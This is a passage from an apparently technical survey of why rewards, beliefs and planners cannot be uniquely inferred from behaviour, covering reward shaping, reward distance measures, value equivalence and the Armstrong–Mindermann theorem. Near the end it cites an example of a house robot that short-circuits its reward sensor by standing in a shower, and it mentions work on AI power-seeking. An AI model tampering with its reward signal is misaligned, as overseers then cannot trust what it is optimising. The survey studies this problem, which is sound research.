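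People may judge a fragment by how good its decisions were, whatever their outcome, rather than by its return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers this case. The judgments then depend on the advantage of each action, Q(s, a) − V(s), and a method based on returns will learn the advantages as if they were rewards. In the two-state world, the advantages are the rewards produced by shaping with Φ = V, so the mistake preserves the ranking of policies. It still misrepresents what the agent values, since staying at B appears to be worth nothing in itself. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) suggests that the equivalence between advantages and shaped rewards may explain why a method based on returns learned good reward functions from people trained to judge decisions.

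### What real comparisons leave out

The result for noisy fragments assumes that people compare every possible fragment with every other, including the empty one. Skalse and colleagues left open what happens when the fragments have a minimum or maximum length. If all of them have the same length, adding a constant to every reward raises both returns equally, so the comparisons don't determine that constant.

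According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the Bradley–Terry model determines the values of a fixed set of items up to an added constant, but only if a chain of comparisons links them. If people compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, the data don't determine the value of a poem relative to a recipe. Similarly, when people compare two answers to the same prompt to train a language model, the choice probability depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards. Adding any amount that depends only on the prompt therefore leaves the choice probability unchanged. If the prompt is the starting state and the answer is the action, adding this amount is potential shaping.

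Pooling comparisons from different people adds another ambiguity. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the mix of preferences in a group, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. For example, one group might split evenly between ranking three answers A, B, C and ranking them C, B, A, while a second group splits evenly between B, C, A and A, C, B. Every pairwise vote is a tie in both groups, but B is never ranked first in the first group and is ranked first by half the people in the second.

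### When combining sources helps

When two data sources are combined, a change to the reward goes undetected only if both sources miss it. The combination is therefore strictly less ambiguous than either source alone if each detects a change that the other misses. Adding a second source gains nothing if the first already detects every change that the second does. For example, if the exact returns of trajectories are known, noiseless comparisons between those trajectories add nothing.

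Together, the Q-function and the exact returns of trajectories determine the reward for every step that the agent can reach. The Q-function reveals shaping, some of which leaves the returns unchanged, and the returns reveal redistribution, which leaves the Q-function unchanged. A change to the reward that affected neither would have to be potential shaping that left every expected reward the same, so Φ(s) would always equal γ times the expected potential of the next state. As in the proof of Theorem 1, this is only possible if the potential is zero everywhere.

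Such pairs are uncommon. Skalse and colleagues found that most data sources have similar kinds of ambiguity within a single environment, and suggested that data from several environments would reduce it more.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

Sorting rewards into groups shows whether two rewards are equivalent, but not how much they differ. The Euclidean distance between them is a misleading measure of that difference. In the two-state world, shaping with Φ(A) = 100 and Φ(B) = 0 moves the reward by about 135 without changing the ranking of policies. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for staying at B are 0.02 apart but rank the policies in opposite order.

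Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, therefore standardize the rewards before measuring the distance. One way is to choose a fixed policy π, compute its value function V^π under each reward, and replace the reward with

Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′)] − V^π(s)

This removes differences due to shaping or redistribution. Dividing the result by its length removes differences in scale. Half the Euclidean distance between the two standardized rewards ranges from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order.

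If π chooses at random in the two-state world, the original reward becomes −0.225 for staying at A, 0.225 for moving from A, 0.725 for staying at B and −0.725 for moving from B. If the original reward includes an extra 1 for moving from A, these values become −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. After scaling, the two rewards are 0.24 apart, although they have the same optimal policy.

The distance limits regret. Suppose we replace one policy with another that a learned reward rates at least as highly. The value lost under the true reward, as a share of the gap in value between its best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance between the two rewards. A matching lower bound guarantees that when the distance is large, some replacement of this kind causes a large loss. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues proved that any other measure with both properties agrees with theirs up to constant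 factors.

Two earlier measures, EPIC and DARD, remove shaping but not redistribution, and neither gives both guarantees. EPIC has the advantage of not needing the dynamics. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random worlds, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of the new measure.

Estimating the distance from samples is harder. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The version of the measure used there has a maximum of 2. The estimates still put the tested rewards in the expected order, with the reversed reward farthest away at 1.71. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies how to compare rewards when samples cover few of the possible transitions.

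### Measuring what remains unknown

According to *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), distance measures are particularly suitable for evaluating a learned reward when data on the true reward are available. An observer inferring an agent's goals has no such data, but can still measure how far apart the remaining candidate rewards are. Skalse and Abate define the diameter of a set of rewards as the largest distance between any two of them. The diameter of the candidate set is zero if the observed policy is a softmax policy, but depends on the particular policy if it is an optimal one. Skalse and Abate expect the diameter to be large in most cases for optimal policies.

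In the two-state world, the diameter for "move at A, stay at B" is about 0.83 out of a maximum of 1, using the measure above. Under the reward at one extreme, it would be almost as good for the agent to stay at A, and under the reward at the other, to keep moving back and forth.

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), rewards are weighted sums of known features, and each demonstration or comparison rules out some of the possible weights. The volume of the remaining region measures how much the data leaves open about the reward. It can be used to compare different kinds of feedback, even across environments, but it doesn't measure how much the differences between the remaining rewards matter for a given use.

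Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, focus on what the learned reward is used for. They object that the framework of groups is hard to apply beyond simple cases, and that it classifies a problem as prone to failure even when the possible loss is tiny. They look instead for the decision with the smallest worst-case loss over all rewards that fit the data, and call that loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task.

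In one example, a simulated person, Alice, values three kinds of objects on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. She prefers always steering right to always steering left by 0.39, and the task is to estimate that number from one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories, all consistent with her values. The rewards that fit these data give answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so the data do not even show which policy she prefers. The midpoint, 0.2, has the smallest worst-case error, 0.82. Most existing methods would pick any reward that fits, and their error could be as large as 1.64.

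## Different rewards and beliefs about the world, same values

The results so far assume that the observer knows the dynamics and that the agent's beliefs about them are correct. Under this assumption, the Q-function determines the reward if the reward depends only on the state and the action. If the agent's beliefs may be wrong, many rewards are compatible with even a complete and exact Q-function.

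### Splitting a Q-value into reward and expectation

Let P(s′ | s, a) stand for the believed dynamics, the probabilities that the agent assigns to the next state. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the reward:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with the sum running over next states s′

The observer can work out V from the Q-table, since V(s′) is the largest Q-value in state s′. The formula then gives a reward for any believed dynamics. An agent with those beliefs and that reward has exactly the observed Q-table, because adding the discounted sum back to the reward gives Q. Q therefore satisfies the agent's Bellman equation, which has only one solution when γ is below 1. The same argument works for a softmax agent if V is the soft value.

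The table below applies the formula to the two-state world, where V(A) = 9 and V(B) = 10. The last two columns give the reward of an agent certain that the action leads to A and of one certain that it leads to B.

| State and action | Q-value | Reward if the agent expects A | Reward if the agent expects B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 8.1 | 0 | −0.9 |
| A, move | 9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B, stay | 10 | 1.9 | 1 |
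| B, move | 8.1 | 0 | −0.9 |

The observer can choose either column in each row, independently of the other rows. If the agent is unsure where an action leads, its reward lies between the two values.

The two agents compared earlier differ only in the row for moving from A. One, the B-seeker, gets 0 and correctly expects to reach B, while the other, the mover, gets 0.9 and expects to remain at A.

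The two agents behave differently if staying at B stops giving a reward. The B-seeker's rewards are then all 0, so it has no reason to move. The mover still expects 0.9 from every move at A, for a total of 9, and it now leaves B as well, because returning to A lets it move again. It would keep moving between the two even after discovering that the move from A leads to B.

The Q-table still limits what the rewards can be. Staying at B has a Q-value of 10, and at most 9 of that can come from what the agent expects to happen next, because no state is worth more than 10. Staying at B must therefore earn at least 1. In general, the best action in the most valuable state must earn at least (1 − γ) times that state's value. Each reward can vary by 0.9 here, which is γ times the difference between the highest and lowest state values.

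In larger worlds, the beliefs contain far more unknowns than the reward. With 100 states and 10 actions, the Q-table and the reward have 1,000 numbers each. The believed dynamics have 99 free probabilities for each state and action, or 99,000 in total, and the Q-table alone restricts none of them.

Some algorithms use the formula to compute rewards. *IQ-Learn* (2021) presents a method that fits a Q-function to an expert's demonstrations, then subtracts the discounted value of the next state from it to get the reward. For a fixed policy and fixed dynamics, each reward corresponds to exactly one Q-function, so the method can search over Q-functions instead of rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that the method cannot detect potential shaping, so finding a unique reward requires further information, such as the reward of one "anchor" action in every state.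 The subtraction also uses the actual dynamics, so it gives the expert's reward only if the expert's beliefs about the dynamics are correct.

### What a learned value function stores

Agents often learn their values without learning what their actions do. In Q-learning, as Rawat and Rust describe it, the agent starts with a guess for every Q-value. After each step, it adjusts the Q-value of the action it took towards

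r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over actions a′

where r is the reward it received and s′ is the state it reached. This needs no model of the dynamics, because the world itself supplies the next state.

After training in the two-state world, the Q-value for moving from A is 9. At every step, the learning rule added r to the discounted future value and kept only the total, so the table contains no record of how much came from each. The learned value function therefore mixes terminal and instrumental value. In chess, for example, a program rewarded only for winning learns to assign a high value to positions with an extra queen. A program rewarded for owning queens could assign the same value to the same position.

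An agent that has only such a table may have no hidden belief, because nothing in the table corresponds to an expectation about where "move" leads. The agent was trained with specific rewards, but many combinations of rewards and dynamics would have produced the same table. If a trained network also contains a separate model of the world, its internals may hold information that its values don't.

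### Many world models, same values

Researchers who build agents have made use of this ambiguity. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) note that an agent with limited memory cannot model everything about its world, and propose that it model only what matters for its plans.

Here, a model is a reward function together with dynamics. A Bellman update takes a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, and computes the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of v at the next state. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. The B-seeker and the mover have value-equivalent models with respect to all policies and the single function V. The inverse Bellman formula generates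 all models equivalent in this sense.

Adding policies or functions to the sets can only reduce the number of equivalent models. In the two-state world, the zero function is enough to distinguish the B-seeker from the mover, because its update contains only the immediate reward.

The dynamics can be undetermined even when the reward is known. Suppose the world had a third state, C, with a value of 8. An action that always leads to A has the same expected next value, 9, as one that leads to B or C with equal probability. With 100 states, each state and action has 99 free transition probabilities, and a single value function gives only one equation for them, leaving 98 undetermined. Grimm and colleagues proved that when the reward is known, only the true dynamics fit if the policies cover every action and there are as many linearly independent functions as states.

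Equivalent models are useful because some are much simpler than the true model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that they can leave out aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained in the usual way, to predict the next state as accurately as possible. They limited the capacity of both kinds and tested them on moving through four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when capacity was very limited. Grimm and colleagues also argue that value equivalence underlies MuZero, DeepMind's program for board games and Atari.

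An agent can therefore plan well with an inaccurate model of its world, and the inaccuracy need not mislead an observer trying to infer its reward. If the agent's beliefs give the same expected next value as the true dynamics for every action, the inverse Bellman formula gives the same reward for both. The inaccuracy matters once the agent has a new goal, because its value function changes and the two models may no longer give the same expected next values. If C became dangerous, for example, it would matter a great deal whether an action led to A for certain or to C half the time.

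### Probability and utility in choices between bets

Decision theorists have studied the same problem in choices between bets. Suppose a person does not care whether they receive an ice cream tomorrow if it is hot or the same ice cream if it is cold. They may think that the two kinds of weather are equally likely and enjoy ice cream equally in both. With a utility of 1, each bet is then worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. But they may instead think that cold weather has a probability of 0.8 and enjoy ice cream four times as much when it is hot:

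0.5 × 1 = 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.2 × 2.5

The bet on cold weather is worth 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 and the bet on hot weather is worth 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, so the person is again indifferent.

This can be done for any set of bets. If p(s) is the probability of state s and u(x) the utility of prize x, an observer can replace p with any other probabilities q that are positive in the same states, and u(x) with u(x) × p(s)/q(s). Every product of probability and utility stays the same, so every choice does too. The new utility is state-dependent, meaning that a prize's value depends on the state in which the person receives it.

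Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the classic attempt to derive beliefs from choices, obtains a unique probability by excluding state-dependent utility. One of its axioms, P4, requires people to bet on the same event whatever the prize. A person violates P4 if they bet on hot weather when the prize is ice cream but on cold weather when the prize is hot chocolate. *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (Wakker and Zank, 1999) shows that removing P4 from Savage's system gives state-dependent expected utility.

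Choices can reveal a violation of P4, but satisfying the axiom does not show that a person values each outcome the same in every state. A person who enjoys everything four times as much in hot weather may still satisfy P4 by betting on the same event for every prize. Savage's system produces a unique probability in this case only because it treats some outcomes as constant, with the same value in every state.

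It is not always obvious which outcomes should count as constant. Suppose a meal costs €10 if prices are low tomorrow and €20 if they are high. A person cares only about meals and is indifferent between receiving €50 if prices are low and €100 if they are high. Two observers can explain this indifference perfectly while attributing different beliefs to the person. One treats a meal as constant and, because each bet pays for five meals, infers that the person considers the two events equally likely. The other treats money as constant, with utility proportional to the amount, and infers that the person assigns high prices a probability of 1/3.

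Other theories keep state-dependent utility and determine the probability in a different way. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, give axioms under which the probabilities are not unique, and offer an economic reason for selecting one distribution. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* compares two later approaches. The first relies on an arbitrary auxiliary probability and does not guarantee a unique result. The second guarantees a unique probability, but it may differ from the one given by Anscombe and Aumann's classic theorem, even when preferences do not depend on the state.

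Evidence beyond actual choices can help. The observer could ask which bet the person would prefer if hot and cold weather were equally likely. If the person says they would trade up to four ice creams in cold weather for one in hot weather, the ratio of the utilities is 4 to 1. Their indifference between the actual bets then shows that they consider cold weather four times as likely as hot weather. But the question is hypothetical, so the observer has to trust that the person knows what they would prefer.

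### Assuming that beliefs are correct

Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, an assumption called rational expectations. With enough data, an observer can then estimate the dynamics from what happens after each action and use them in place of the agent's beliefs. Most IRL methods make the same assumption when they use the real dynamics to explain a person's behavior. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong identifying assumption.

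If the assumption is wrong, the error in the beliefs becomes an error in the reward. Comparing the inverse Bellman formula for the believed and the actual dynamics gives the size of this error:

inferred reward − true reward = γ × (next value the agent expects − next value it will actually get on average)

The mover expects the next state to be worth 9 but reaches one worth 10, so the observer infers that the mover gets a reward of 0 for moving, which is 0.9 too low.

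Optimism has the opposite effect. Suppose a lottery ticket costs €2 and pays €1,000 with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so its expected payout is €1. A gambler who believes the odds are 1 in 400 expects €2.50 and buys the ticket to make money. An observer who assumes the gambler knows the odds will infer that the gambler values playing at €1 or more as entertainment. If the gambler then learned the true odds, they would stop playing, but the observer would expect them to continue.

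Besides false beliefs, a flexible reward function can absorb observation errors and the effects of unavailable options, as Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*. For instance, drivers who never take a closed road may appear to dislike it.

### Inferring beliefs from known goals

An observer who knows the reward can instead solve for the agent's beliefs. In the two-state world, an agent that gets 0 for moving from A and whose Q-value for that move is 9 must expect a next state worth 10, so it must be certain of reaching B.

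Professional tennis is a rare real case in which the reward is fairly clear. Rawat and Rust consider it reasonable to assume that a server gets 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) studied whether top players serve in the best direction (to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body). They used a public database of professional matches and modeled each service game with 324 states, which combine the score with the directions of the two previous first serves.

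They estimated the actual chance that each kind of serve would succeed, then calculated the best serving strategy for each pair of players. With that strategy, Rafael Nadal would have won 91.5% of his service games against Novak Djokovic instead of 71%, and Djokovic would have won 93.7% of his against Nadal instead of 83%. These figures assume that the receiver does not adapt. Small mistakes add up because of tennis's scoring system. Raising the chance of winning a point from 50% to 55% raises the chance of winning the service game from 50% to 62.3%.

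To explain the mistakes, Anderson and colleagues estimated what the servers would have to believe about their chances under three models, in which the server tries to win only the current serve, the current point or the whole service game. The current-point model usually fit best. The serves were nearly optimal given the beliefs it implied, so Anderson and colleagues attribute the mistakes mainly to false beliefs about the players' strengths and weaknesses rather than to poor planning.

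This conclusion depends on how far ahead the players look. The model in which servers plan for the whole game implied different beliefs, and Anderson and colleagues nearly always rejected it because those beliefs were too pessimistic compared with the measured chances. They therefore inferred how the players plan from an assumption about how wrong the players' beliefs could plausibly be. Even when the reward is known, beliefs can't be identified from behavior if the planner is unknown.

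Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a much more general result for agents that can pursue many different goals on request. A goal can consist of up to n subgoals that the agent must achieve in order. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer who sees only the agent's policy for each goal can estimate P with an error of at most

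√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and an agent that always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1 when n = 51 and at most 0.01 when n = 5,001. For an agent that succeeds only half as often as possible, the error is at most 0.1 when n = 101.

In this method, an observer gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and sees which one it pursues. One goal might be for an action to succeed at most 30 times in 50 attempts, and the other for it to succeed more than 30 times. A competent agent pursues the more likely goal. The observer can estimate how often the action succeeds by changing the number 30 and noting where the agent switches goals.

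Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The theorem covers only worlds that the agent can observe fully. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses worlds that the agent can observe only partly.

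The result requires long-term goals. If all the goals concern what happens immediately after the next action, even an optimal agent's policy gives no information about the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing a policy that is optimal for such goals whatever the transition probabilities are.

The theorem recovers the true dynamics because it assumes the agent succeeds in the real world. To recover the agent's beliefs, the observer has to assume instead that the agent does well according to its own model of the world. The same method then returns that model, accurate or not. Richens and colleagues consider this assumption weaker than Savage's, because the agent can be a poor planner and need not rank all its options. The observer still has to know which goal the agent is pursuing at any time.

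### Estimating rewards and beliefs together

Often the observer knows neither the reward nor the beliefs. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) look for the combination of the two that makes the observed behavior most likely. They reason that an expert's choices contain information about actions the expert never takes. For instance, if someone always walks around a forest, crossing it is probably difficult.

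They tested the method on a grid based on satellite images. A simulated expert could move in four directions or stay where it was. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 in open terrain and 0.3 in forest. The reward depended only on the brightness of the image and whether the expert had reached its goal. The method had to learn two weights for the reward and 45 parameters for the dynamics. It needed far fewer demonstrations than two existing methods to predict the expert's behavior well, and its estimates also worked better on a second map.

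These results depend on strong restrictions. All forest squares had the same dynamics, so the method could apply what it learned in one to the others. Herman and colleagues also assumed in the experiment that the expert knew the true dynamics, so the method could learn about the expert's beliefs from the outcomes of the expert's moves. Their general formulation allows the expert's beliefs to differ from the true dynamics, but the experiment did not test whether the method could detect a false belief.

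*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method for inferring what people want when they have false beliefs. The method uses a person's actions on several tasks with known rewards to estimate the dynamics that would make those actions close to optimal. It then treats these dynamics as the person's beliefs when inferring what they want in a new task.

A single known task is not enough to determine a person's beliefs about what their actions do. If the task is to reach a certain square, any behavior looks reasonable for someone who believes that every action leads straight to that square. Each further task has its own value function, which puts another constraint on the same beliefs, as in the analysis by Grimm and colleagues.

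In one experiment, a simulated user moved around a 7-by-7 grid but had mixed up the controls, so that pressing "left" might move it down. Each of the 49 squares was the target of one task. The estimates of the user's beliefs became more accurate with more tasks, and the beliefs were easier to learn when the user mixed up the controls in the same way everywhere. An IRL method failed to learn the user's reward when it assumed the user's beliefs were correct, but succeeded when it used the estimated beliefs. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which estimated rewards and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

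Reddy and colleagues also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. Their actions were best explained by a belief that the game was slower than it really was. A program then used this inferred belief to work out where each player was trying to go, and chose the action that would get there in the real game. With its help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

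It is less certain that the players really believed the game was slower. The assisted spacecraft flew 30% more slowly on average, which would also help players who understood the game but could not react in time. Reddy and colleagues also mention that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort. The estimated beliefs can be useful for assistance in all these cases, but they may partly describe how people plan or act rather than what they think is true.

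### Changing rewards and transitions separately

An experimenter who can intervene can separate rewards from expectations more directly. In a reward revaluation, the experimenter changes what an outcome is worth, for example by removing the reward for B. In a transition revaluation, the experimenter changes where an action leads and makes sure the agent knows. If "move" at A now left the agent at A, the B-seeker would have no reason to choose it, but the mover would still choose it. Either test would distinguish the two agents despite their identical Q-tables.

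The tests work only if the agent updates its values. Suppose the B-seeker learned its Q-table by trial and error and has not visited B since the rewards there stopped. Its Q-value for moving from A is still 9, so it moves, as if it valued the move itself. After it has visited B often enough, its Q-value for staying there falls, and then its Q-value for moving from A falls too.

*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad et al., 2017) used both kinds of change to study how people store values. Participants first learned which sequences of states led to which rewards. The experimenters then changed either the rewards or the transitions later in the sequences, and tested whether participants changed their preferences at the start. People adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. This fits an agent that remembers which states usually follow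 which and combines these predictions with up-to-date rewards. Such an agent would quickly stop making the move from A to B if B no longer gave a reward, but it might keep making that move for a while after it stopped leading to B, even though the agent wanted only to be at B.

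## Different planners and rewards, same policy

Changing what an outcome is worth can distinguish the B-seeker from the mover only if we assume that both agents try to get as much reward as possible. Without that assumption, an agent that stops going to B once staying there earns nothing may have wanted to be at B, or it may have disliked B and gone there because it always picks the worst option.

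Armstrong and Mindermann studied how much behavior reveals when the observer knows the dynamics and the complete policy but not the planner. In their setup, the policy gives one action for each state, all rewards lie between −1 and 1, and any function from rewards to policies counts as a possible planner.

### Any reward fits any policy

Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward.

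Suppose the agent's reward in the two-state world is 1 for leaving B and 0 for everything else. The planner from the proof maps this reward to the observed policy, so the agent may stay in B forever even though all it wants is to leave.

The second part of the theorem starts from the planner instead. If a planner returns the observed policy for at least one reward, the planner and that reward are a compatible pair. This is true by definition, so the policy rules out only planners that could never produce it, such as one that always stays.

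Probabilities do not help unless the observer already has a view about which planners are likely. The probability of the policy given a reward is a sum over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this is undefined without P(p). Treating all planners as equally likely defines it, but then the observer learns nothing about the reward. The two-state world has four deterministic policies. If the observer considers a finite list of rewards, a planner assigns one of these policies to each reward on the list. For any reward on the list, exactly a quarter of all planners assign it the policy "move at A, stay at B", so the observed behavior is equally likely under every reward.

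### Degenerate pairs and the negated pair

Three compatible pairs are especially easy to build because they require only the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. The first combines an "indifferent" planner, which returns the observed policy for every reward, with a reward of 0 for everything. The second combines the greedy planner with a reward of 1 for each action the agent takes and 0 for each action it doesn't. The third combines the negative of that reward with an anti-greedy planner, which picks the action with the lowest reward.

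To reverse a planner, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that does with R what p does with −R, so −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) fits the policy, then (−p, −R) always fits too:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

The table shows the three degenerate pairs for the two-state world, along with the optimal planner and its negation. The last column gives the regret of an agent that starts at A, measured by the reward in the same row.

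| Planner | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move | Regret from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Negated optimal | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 9 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Negated greedy | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 10 |

All five agents act identically, but they differ in how well they do by their own rewards. The greedy agent gets everything it wants at every step. The negated greedy agent loses 1 at every step and could have avoided this by staying at A. A helper that chose a negated pair and then tried to maximize its reward would keep the agent away from B, the only thing the agent in the first row wants.

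This ambiguity remains even when the agent's choices are noisy. The argument for the negated pair uses only the definition of −p, so it also applies to a softmax planner.

### Why more environments do not help

Some kinds of ambiguity disappear when the observer sees the agent in other environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied an observer who can choose the environment's dynamics and knows that the agent is optimal. They proved that this observer can use a small number of experiments to determine any non-constant reward that depends only on the state, except for its scale and an added constant.

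Suppose, for example, that the agent's best state has a reward of 1, its worst has 0, and the observer wants to know the reward of a third state, C. The agent must choose between staying at C forever and a gamble that puts it in the best state forever with probability q and in the worst state otherwise. An optimal agent gambles if q is greater than the reward of C. The observer can find the reward to within 0.001 in ten experiments by starting at q = 0.5 and halving the remaining range after each choice.

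Every step of this procedure relies on the agent taking the better option. An agent that always takes the worse option, and whose rewards are all reversed, makes the same ten choices.

Theorem 1 also covers any collection of environments. The observer can treat the collection as one large world whose state includes a label for the current environment. For any reward in this larger world, some planner returns the agent's policy in every environment.

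New environments can still rule out particular planner-reward pairs. Suppose the two actions at A swap effects and the agent switches from "move" to "stay" to still reach B. This rules out the greedy planner with a fixed reward of 1 for choosing "move" at A. But the greedy planner fits again if its reward depends on the actions' current effects, and the negated optimal pair fits without any change. Shaping ambiguity is much easier to remove, since two environments can be enough.

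### A bound on regret

An observer who cannot determine the reward might still look for a cautious policy that does reasonably well under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, to show that no such policy exists. Whatever policy π a helper follows, some reward makes its regret at least half the worst possible:

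max Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ max Regret(π′, R)

The left maximum is over all rewards R, and the right maximum is over all rewards R and all policies π′.

The proof compares a reward R with its negation. Let M be the highest value any policy can achieve under R, and m the lowest. If the helper's policy has value x under R, its regret is M − x. Under −R, the same policy has value −x and the best possible value is −m, so its regret is x − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is at least (M − m)/2. M − m is also the largest regret any policy can have under R, so choosing the R that maximizes M − m gives the bound.

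In the two-state world, let R be 1 for staying and −1 for moving, in both states. The best policy is worth 10 and the worst −10, so the largest possible regret is 20. A helper that always stays has regret 0 under R and 20 under −R. A helper that flips a coin at every step has regret 10 under both rewards, and no helper can have regret below 10 under both.

Everitt and colleagues proved the bound for a learning agent whose reward signal may be wrong. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Whether the robot stays in the shower or bakes cakes instead, the reading for that choice may be false, because any true reward is consistent with the readings, given a suitable error. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the person's behavior takes the place of the reading, and the planner is the source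 of the error.

The bound assumes that the helper gets no further information and that both R and −R remain possible, but it doesn't require every conceivable reward to remain possible. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two states and only two possible rewards, one for being in each state. Without discounting, alternating between the states is an optimal worst-case strategy for the helper, and it loses half of the attainable value under either reward.

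The bound also concerns only the worst case. If the helper in the two-state example had good reason to be 99% sure of R, always staying would have an expected regret of only 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. By Theorem 1, however, behavior alone can't justify such confidence.

### The is–ought comparison

Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as an instance of the is–ought problem. David Hume argued that facts about what is never imply what ought to be without some extra assumption. In Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the agent's behavior is the "is" and its reward is the "ought".

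The comparison fits best when someone plans to act on the inferred reward. What a person wants is arguably a fact about that person, and similar ambiguities arise for ordinary physical facts. A thermometer's reading depends on the temperature and the calibration, so any reading fits any temperature under some calibration. But people can check a thermometer in ice water, whose temperature they know. To check a planner in the same way, an observer would need a person whose wants were already known, and learning what a person wants requires judging which of their choices were mistakes. Professional tennis comes close, but only because it is reasonable to assume that the server wants to win.

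A related problem in economics arises even when people are perfectly rational. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue in *Choices, situations, and happiness* that choices alone can never reveal which situations make people better off, even with unlimited data. For example, someone on a diet might order salad whether or not the menu includes cake. Their orders do not reveal whether they are happier in a restaurant where they don't have to resist cake.

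### Does the result matter for real agents?

One objection is that a theorem about every conceivable planner reveals little about people, who are neither indifferent to everything nor trying to harm themselves. Everitt and colleagues call their own version "not surprising", because allowing every kind of error removes any connection between the signal and the true reward. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper similarly complained that it makes strong claims about human behavior without any experiments on humans. Another thought the regret bound added little to the earlier theorem and advised emphasizing the paper's argument that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem either.

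In a comment on a blog post by Armstrong about the result, a reader argued that one example is enough to dismiss the negated pair. The reader had used a knife to make a sandwich that morning when they could have stabbed themselves. Under the negated reward, they would have wanted to be stabbed. The reader concluded that "we have plenty of natural assumptions to choose from". Armstrong replied that any particular reward is easy to reject, but that a huge number remain, and that nobody had stated the natural assumptions precisely enough to make IRL work.

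The sandwich example shows that a very weak assumption, that people generally don't want to be stabbed, eliminates an absurd explanation. But the assumption is about what people want, and the observer did not get it from the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about everyday life. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. It is unclear how many are needed. The post *other versions of no free lunch in value learning* guesses that a few will probably be enough, though perhaps more than some optimists expect.

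Excluding only absurd planners can still leave many rewards consistent with an agent's behavior. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning what to do, and assumes only that its average regret shrinks towards zero. This assumption excludes an agent that persistently seeks the worst outcome, but in general the agent's behavior reveals only which action it prefers in each state.

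The opposite extreme, assuming that people choose optimally, is false. Rawat and Rust point out that people cannot be perfect optimizers because AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, beats all of them at chess. An observer who assumed perfect play would have to conclude that a player who lost a queen by mistake wanted to lose it. Rawat and Rust add that there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of agents with limited rationality, or on determining whether their mistakes come from poor optimization or false beliefs.

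### Persuasion or override

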